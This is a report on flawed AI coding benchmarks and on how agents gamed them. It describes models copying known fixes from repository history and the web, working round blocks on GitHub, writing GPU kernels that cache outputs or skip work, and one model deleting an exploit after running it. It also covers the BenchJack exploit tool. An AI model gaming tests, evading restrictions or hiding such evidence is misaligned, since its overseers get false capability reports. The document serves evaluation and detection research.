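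OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which tests reject correct code. An issue in pylint, a tool for checking Python code, asked for type information to appear in diagrams. The project's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue never mentions that name, so an agent can add the type information correctly and still fail as soon as the tests load.

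### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude flawed tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 it reported that many flawed tasks had passed this review.

The new audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required unstated details of the code, as in the pylint example. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One task from SymPy, an algebra library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous faults.

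The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a strong model often failed them, and tasks with overly strict tests are likely to end up in such a group. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, where a test that accepts wrong patches would be more likely to go unnoticed.

A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement on the sound tasks.

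A model can still pass some of the flawed tasks if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate version of Django that introduced it.

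OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions word for word. In one case Gemini needed only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the reference patches and could have given away details in its questions, so a second model checked the most serious cases for such leaks.

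These examples are strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised or how much this raised its score. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points in the experiment with disguised code described earlier, which gives a better idea of how large the effect could be.

### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after another audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

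An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, which gave a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The engineers considered weak coverage the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

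The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter had missed. An informal audit of the full set, described on the LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tasks with weak tests, which are still solvable. Without the tasks whose main flaw was weak coverage, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the informal range.

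OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it has a commercial interest in which ones people trust. It also chose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit by looking at its own model's failures, so it was likely to turn up tests that had lowered its scores. But other organisations have raised similar doubts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

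### Stricter tests for patches that had passed

To find tests that are too weak, Yu, Zhu and colleagues started from patches that had passed. Their method, UTBoost, has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the issue, the project's code and the existing tests, and writes additional tests.
2. Software runs the new tests on the project with the reference patch and again with an agent's patch.
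3. If the results differ, the software flags the task.
4. Two of the researchers examine the patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

The researchers also found a fault in the scoring software, which reads test names and results from a log. When an entry ran over two lines, the software could read a comment as a test name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests in more than half of the tasks. The researchers repaired the software and re-scored leaderboard entries from December 2024 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks.

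| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Patches that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the repaired software | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total, without double counting | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

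The 345 wrong patches had little effect on individual scores. They averaged about four per entry, or 1.3 percentage points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified. The leader on Verified, an Amazon agent, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with devlo, which had been second with 54.2%. Many agents had been less than a point apart, so small corrections changed their order.

These counts are probably too low because UTBoost can examine only tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it finds a fault only if GPT-4o generates a test that exposes it.

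### Flawed tasks in Verilog benchmarks

In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang and colleagues reported flaws in roughly 5% to 10% of the tasks in each Verilog benchmark. Every model had failed all of these flawed tasks. An agent compared a model's circuit with the reference circuit and then with the description. If the model had followed the description correctly, the agent looked for a mismatch between the description and the test. Engineers then checked the flaws it reported.

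| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by every model | Confirmed as flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval Machine, version 1 | 143 | 13 | 11 (7.7%) |
| VerilogEval Human, version 1 | 156 | 21 | 14 (9.0%) |
| VerilogEval Human, version 2 | 156 | 18 | 8 (5.1%) |
| RTLLM | 50 | 8 | 5 (10.0%) |
| CVDP, completing a circuit | 94 | 11 | 4 (4.3%) |
| CVDP, writing from a specification | 77 | 28 | 5 (6.5%) |

Across the six rows, 47 of the 99 failed tasks (47%) were flawed. This share is the closest comparison with OpenAI's 59.4%, but a loose one, because o3 sometimes solved the tasks in OpenAI's audit, whereas no model had solved these 99.

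Some of the flaws resemble those in SWE-bench. One description omitted the requirement that the circuit be named `TopModule`. GPT-4o wrote the correct logic but failed because it named the circuit `TopLevel`. Another description included sample code with a syntax error that models tended to copy.

When the researchers corrected the descriptions, GPT-4o gained 2.6 points on the second version of VerilogEval Human and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.6. The flaws had hidden only a little of GPT-4o's ability. Like OpenAI's first audit, this one started from failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong circuits. Such tests are probably a larger problem for Verilog, given how many designs pass their testbench but fail formal equivalence checking.

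### How flawed tests reward overfitting

Flawed tests can give a weaker model a higher score than a stronger one. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, Model A is better at programming, but Model B has memorised some of the original fixes.

| Tasks | A: correct | A: passed | B: correct | B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with sound tests | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 whose tests require an unstated name | 20 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
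| 10 with weak tests | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 68 | 71 | 75 |

Model A solves more tasks correctly but scores lower. It loses 20 points because it uses sensible names that the tests don't accept. Model B has memorized 15 of the required names and gains another 4 points from wrong patches that happen to pass.

An agent can't deliberately fit a patch to tests it hasn't seen. But a developer who trained several versions and selected the highest-scoring one would choose Model B over Model A. Every later choice based on the same benchmark would again favour memorised names and fixes that are just good enough to pass.

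The scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that models passed many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the others would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 10.3 points came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 34.1%, the minimum is 14.4 points. Tasks whose main flaw was weak coverage can account for at most 9.4 points, so the model must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or poor descriptions. It may have memorised or looked up the fixes, or guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code.

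### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be unsuitable for the project, for instance because it is hard to read or duplicates existing code. The project's maintainers review each proposed patch, or pull request (PR), and decide whether to merge it into the main code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a study in which maintainers reviewed patches for SWE-bench tasks.

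Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual, except that they couldn't run automatic checks and didn't require the patches to include new tests.

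As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, or their standards have changed since the patches were merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

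After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The average gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these differences may partly reflect individual taste.

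METR also estimated the length of task that each model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each refusal:

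- the patch didn't resolve the issue correctly
- it broke other code
- its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

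The 24-point gap alone is not evidence of overfitting. SWE-bench never measured readability, so a gap would exist even if nobody had tuned a model to the benchmark. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults.

Overfitting would make test scores rise faster than acceptance rates from one model to the next. METR found that they did, by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were state of the art when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The study clearly shows that SWE-bench scores overstate how much of the models' code is ready to merge, but not whether developers have made this worse by tuning models to the benchmark.

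METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, to look for correct ones. They found an acceptable patch for only one issue (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. The sample also wasn't random, and most of the models were weaker than those held back mainly by flawed tests. A weak model fails most tasks because its patch is wrong, so strict tests cause few of its failures.

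### Benchmarks that score code quality

Asking maintainers to review every new patch is slow and expensive. FrontierCode instead has them write down their standards in advance. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after and spent over 40 hours on each task.

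Each FrontierCode task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are *blockers*, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. The overall score is therefore not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. If two of five attempts clear the blockers and meet 80% and 60% of the criteria by weight, the pass rate is 40% but the average score is 28%.

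Ordinary tests cover only some of the criteria. The software runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail if they are meaningful. Another check limits which files the patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model judges readability and style, and can adapt the reference tests to the names the agent chose, which would prevent failures like the one in pylint.

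In one task, the agent must write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. One of the blockers catches this mistake, but a test of the output would not, because the output is correct until someone changes where the function sends its warnings. The lines of a single message would then go to different places.

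Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition emphasised the lower score, which is partly due to the choice of tasks.

The announcement also claims more accurate grading than SWE-Bench Pro, but it applies its figure of an 81% reduction to wrong patches that pass in one place and to all grading errors in another. To find weaknesses before release, task authors tested the grading with deliberately incomplete solutions and with valid alternatives that should pass. This should catch many flaws, but the grading model is itself a proxy, and developers could eventually train models to write code that it rates highly.

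Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
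| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

Cognition's own coding model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last. Overfitting to the old version of the benchmark could explain the drop, because Cognition made that version and could have used it to choose between versions of the model, even without training on the tasks. But three other models also lost about 20 points, and SWE-2 may just be worse at large changes.

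Scale AI is also expanding its evaluations beyond bug fixes. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a planned leaderboard for refactoring, in which agents must make code easier to read and maintain without changing what it does.

### Audit trails for leaderboards

Cognition keeps its tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*. Making tasks public doesn't solve the problem if an audit's task-level results stay private. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without listing which tasks were broken.

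This omission makes existing scores hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and a model scores 80.3%. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% (50.3 of 70 points), if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it failed only broken tasks. Anyone with the model's results and a list of the broken tasks could calculate the exact figure.

Ganhotra's article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would accompany each score and include:

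- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state
- what the developers did to detect or limit leaks of the answers
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one
- the uncertainty that remains

Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a private software benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their launch announcements while continuing to report the affected scores.

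An audit trail could make overfitting easier if it included a public list of unstated requirements. Developers would see exactly which names the tests require, and future models might learn them in training. Benchmark makers could avoid this by correcting the task descriptions, or by publishing only the second score and the identifiers of the broken tasks. For private benchmarks, an outside reviewer could examine the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

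An automatic check can find some of the flaws much more cheaply than OpenAI's audits, which required several engineers for every task. UTBoost cost about $1.60 per task in model fees, or less than $1,300 for SWE-bench Lite and Verified together. It also required 300 hours of server time and the researchers' own review.

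## Shortcuts found by inspecting solutions and run logs

To find out how a particular AI system passed the tests, researchers read the finished code, read the *run log* (a record of the agent's commands, searches and messages), or check whether the measured result is physically possible. Researchers can't learn this by auditing the tests.

A careful reader can spot code that returns a stored answer. But a patch copied from the project's own later fix looks like good engineering, and only the run log shows where it came from. The log also matters when an agent removes the evidence. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview deleted an exploit after running it. Without the code or the log, a reader can still identify a result as false if it exceeds a physical limit.

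### A speed limit from memory and arithmetic

A GPU can move only so many bytes per second between its memory and its processing units. A kernel can't finish before it has moved its data, so

least possible time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

Suppose a kernel must replace the negative numbers in a table of 4,096 × 4,096 entries with zeros. At 4 bytes per entry, the table takes up 67.1 million bytes. The kernel must read the table and write a result of the same size, so it moves 134.2 million bytes in total. If the GPU can move 3 trillion bytes per second, this takes at least about 45 microseconds. A kernel timed at 10 microseconds can't have done all the work, even if its output passed the test.

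Arithmetic sets a second limit. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, calculated that multiplying two tables of this size requires moving at least 201.3 million bytes and performing 137.4 billion operations. On the same GPU, moving the data takes at least 67 microseconds. At 400 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes at least 344 microseconds. The GPU can do both at once, so the minimum total time is the longer of the two.

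A legitimate kernel can beat the calculated memory limit if an earlier run left some of the data in the processor's cache, and it can beat the arithmetic limit by using less precise numbers. Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore calculated the limit for 16-bit arithmetic and flagged a kernel only if it was more than 10% faster than that limit.

This lets many shortcuts go undetected. If 16-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, the limit in the example falls to 172 microseconds. A kernel that needs 500 microseconds for the full multiplication could skip half the work and finish in 250 microseconds, still well above the limit. In the NVIDIA experiments, most of the kernels that took shortcuts were too slow for this check to catch.

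### Sakana's kernels and cached outputs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Outside programmers soon found faults in some of the fastest kernels. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a weakness in the evaluation code, and it revised its claims.

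Hari and colleagues later reviewed Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, a language model examined the fastest kernel listed as correct. If that kernel took a shortcut or only called existing library functions, the model moved on to the next fastest. The archive had no correct kernel for two tasks. For the other 57, the model examined 450 kernels and accepted one kernel each for 52 tasks.

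The accepted kernels averaged 1.13 times the speed of PyTorch by Sakana's own timings. The NVIDIA team, which was comparing the kernels with its own system, didn't rerun them. The 398 rejected kernels include some that gave correct answers through ordinary library calls, so the count doesn't measure how often Sakana's system cheated.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at the Chinese company Intellifusion. The agents were speeding up an operation that sends each piece of text to a few of a language model's many sub-networks. In early runs, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000-fold. The benchmark timed each kernel repeatedly on the same data, and the agents had written kernels that saved their first output and returned it in later runs. The answers were correct, but a real user would supply new data each time and get no such speedup.

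A very large speedup isn't proof of a shortcut, though. The team's final kernel for another task, picking the 2,048 most relevant pieces of a text, averaged 1,101 times the speed of the PyTorch version. If a text has no more than 2,048 pieces, the answer is all of them, so the kernel skips the scoring that the PyTorch version still performs. This works for every text that short, and 69 of the 128 test inputs were. Comparing the kernel's speed with a physical limit is a better check here than the speedup, which also depends on how inefficient the original program was.

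In response to the saved outputs, Luo and colleagues added rules to every agent's instructions that banned reusing results between runs and any shortcut specific to the test data. They didn't read the kernels' code, so they had no direct check that the agents had complied. The official evaluation of a kernel-writing contest supports one of the results. In that evaluation, the final kernel for the sub-network task ran 1.71 times as fast as a specialist library, compared with about 1.97 times in the team's own measurements.

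### Combining speed limits with a model-based detector

The main NVIDIA experiment used 59 tasks from KernelBench and three OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2). Each version of the agent had 40 attempts per task. Some versions wrote low-level GPU code, while others wrote short specifications in a new language that a compiler turned into kernels. Some also used the speed limit to guide the search.

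After the runs, Hari and colleagues applied three filters:

- the speed limit
- a language model that compared each kernel with the original program and a description of the work required
- a program that flagged attempts containing only library calls

The language model could classify an attempt as having no issues, minor issues or gaming. The researchers kept attempts with minor issues, such as a kernel that saves a model's weights and would give wrong answers if the weights later changed. The filtered results may therefore still include kernels that fail in some real uses.

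The paper reports that the filters removed between 7 and 314 attempts per version of the agent, which is 0.3% to 13% of each version's 2,360 attempts (59 × 40). These shares are approximate, because the paper's table for GPT-5-mini lists 395 removed attempts (17%) for one version.

The stronger models took more shortcuts. The detector found 104 to 139 kernels with fixed or stored outputs in each version that used GPT-5.2, but few in the versions that used weaker models. Hari and colleagues suggest that making a stored result pass the test takes sophisticated reasoning. All three models produced kernels that skipped a required step.

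Once an attempt had used a shortcut, later attempts on the same task tended to keep it. The researchers labelled these cases "inherited gaming" and found them more common with stronger models. A hundred flagged attempts may therefore come from only a few discoveries. One undetected shortcut early in a search can also waste most of the remaining attempts.

The filters changed the comparison between agents as well as their scores. With GPT-5.2 and the new language, the average speedup was nearly the same without guidance (2.85) as with it (2.79). Without the filters, the unguided agent would have looked far better, with an average of 5.34 against 3.57.

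Some flagged kernels exploited a fault in the task. In one KernelBench task, the steps cancel out, so the answer is always zero. Models often detected this and wrote kernels that output zeros without doing the calculation. Such a kernel is correct on every input, so it would pass a held-out test, and it would be useful to an engineer who needed that calculation. But it is no evidence of a model's skill at writing fast kernels, and the researchers excluded the task.

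### Fixes left in repository history

In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, a project's repository may still contain later versions of the code that include the fix, which an agent can find and copy.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that while the coding-model company Poolside was training Laguna M.1 by reinforcement learning, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Poolside became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, and traced the rise to fixes in the repository history.

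Even with the later history removed, the agent looked for the projects on GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, it searched web archives and collections of published software packages. Some of these searches failed. Poolside found the same weakness in the history of other benchmarks, including Multi-SWE-bench, and similar behaviour in other companies' agents. The post gives no corrected score for the training run, so the size of the false gain is unknown.

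Some searches were harder to judge. While reconstructing a program that simulates light, the agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it for ideas without copying it. Programmers often do this, and Adams and colleagues don't consider it clear cheating.

The same fault affected a published score. IQuestLab claimed that its IQuest-Coder-V1 model solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the repository history. Outsiders could find the copying because IQuestLab had published its run logs. The company then repeated the test with the official software and corrected the score to 76.2%, according to the technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The first test had used outdated copies of the projects that still contained the later fixes.

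### Scores with the answers out of reach

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, measured the effect of these lookups by blocking them. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Cursor removed the repository history and blocked the internet, except for approved sources of software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor made both changes together, so these results don't show the effect of internet access alone.

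Cursor also had an AI agent read the logs of 731 Opus 4.8 runs without knowing which had passed. The agent concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs, mostly from the public web.

The share of copied answers greatly overstates how much copying raised the score. If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, they account for about 55 percentage points of the original 87.1. But the score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor blocked the lookups, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without them. The IQuest-Coder figures are similar, since a quarter of 81.4% is about 20 points but the corrected score was only 5.2 points lower. Some of the remaining successes could still come from memorised fixes.

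Some of the drop for Opus 4.8 might come from tasks on which it had used the internet legitimately, such as to read documentation. The tiny loss for Opus 4.6 suggests that the restrictions themselves do little harm, but a newer model may also make more legitimate use of the web.

The restrictions also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages. The table shows six of the models at their highest listed settings.

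| Model | Normal access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 rises from last place to third, and Composer 2.5 falls from third to last. Opus 4.8 appears to be 14.8 points better than Opus 4.6 with normal access but only 6.0 points better with restricted access, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappears.

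Cursor has a commercial interest in how its rivals score, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The size of the drops also depends on the setup. Cursor used copies of the projects made before SWE-bench's developers removed later fixes from the history, and agents tried more shortcuts when told to keep working without stopping. But *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) also reports a drop of 21.48 points for another model, GLM-5.2, under controls against such shortcuts.

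### High scores without solving any tasks

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how high an AI agent could score through scoring exploits alone. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% on six benchmarks without solving any tasks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer tasks.

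In a paper the following month, the Berkeley researchers extended the work to ten benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's scoring software, look for flaws and build a working exploit. The exploit must go through the official scoring process and use only information and actions that an AI model would have during a normal test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. Wang and colleagues divide them into eight kinds:

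- the agent and the scorer share an environment
- the agent can reach the answers
- the scorer runs code that the agent has written
- text in an answer can influence a language model that acts as judge
- the scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words
- the scoring rules have gaps that allow credit for unfinished work
- the scorer trusts results that the agent could have changed
- the agent has more permissions than it needs

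The study shows that these benchmarks were vulnerable, but it provides no evidence that developers obtained their published scores by exploiting them. BenchJack set out to find exploits and could study the scoring software in advance, whereas an ordinary agent is trying to solve a task and may never see that software. The Poolside and Cursor cases are evidence that agents exploit one of these flaws, access to the answers, without being told to.

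The researchers also used BenchJack to repair four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, alternating between finding exploits and fixing the flaws. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. It fell to zero within three rounds for OSWorld and for WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. However, the researchers used the same tool to find the flaws and check the repairs, so a different attacker might still succeed.

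### Limits of isolation, instructions and detectors

*Isolation* puts the answers and the scorer out of the agent's reach. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes repository history after the date of each issue. Isolation does not stop an agent from using fixes it has memorised, and partial isolation can leave other answers within reach. Cursor's restricted environment still allowed access to package collections, which are among the places where Poolside's agent had looked for fixes.

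Some tasks can't be fully isolated because they require the agent to download files or use online services. Isolation can also make a test less realistic, since programmers normally use the internet and the project's history. To see how an agent will perform in that setting, a company could leave access open and use private projects whose fixes nobody has published, as Cursor does in its own benchmark.

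Instructions against shortcuts are easy to add, but they work better in some cases than others. Poolside told its agent not to copy fixes from the web or the repository history. This reduced the copying but did not end it. Hari and colleagues repeated their GPT-5-mini experiment with added rules against gaming and against relying only on library calls. The table shows the number of flagged attempts with and without these rules.

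| Version of the agent | Library calls only: before | Library calls only: after | Gaming: before | Gaming: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 113 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| New language | 345 | 51 | 50 | 95 |
| Speed-limit guidance | 15 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Both | 63 | 26 | 35 | 19 |

The rules greatly reduced the use of library calls alone, but total gaming rose from 97 attempts to 126. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the rules encouraged gaming, because the researchers counted attempts with both faults only under library calls, which may have hidden some of the earlier gaming. Agents that could no longer rely on library calls also wrote more of their own kernels, which gave them more chances to take shortcuts. Adams and colleagues point out that clear rules also let developers fairly penalise an agent for breaking them, once it has been told what counts as cheating.

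*Detectors* can review far more code and logs than people can. Adams and colleagues found them highly effective in early tests on specific kinds of shortcut, but a detector built for known shortcuts can miss new ones. The NVIDIA team tried to avoid this by giving its detector a description of the work that every legitimate kernel must do. Detectors can also reject good work, as when two language models flagged the legitimate 64-channel kernel described earlier. Wang and colleagues say that reviewing every run is expensive, and they cite several studies that found detectors unreliable. Cursor's 63% figure relies on a single AI auditor's verdicts, but its restricted test supports the broader finding without using those verdicts.

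Inspection can establish that a particular shortcut happened, but published cases are a poor guide to how often shortcuts happen. Poolside investigated because its score had jumped by a suspicious amount, and a false gain of two points might have gone unnoticed. Outsiders caught the IQuest-Coder error because the company had published its logs, which many developers don't do. Cursor's audit of 731 runs comes closer to measuring a rate, but all the runs used one model on one benchmark.

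Reviewing a random sample of successful runs, including those with unremarkable scores, would give a better estimate. The sample would have to be fairly large to rule out rare shortcuts. If reviewers found none in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
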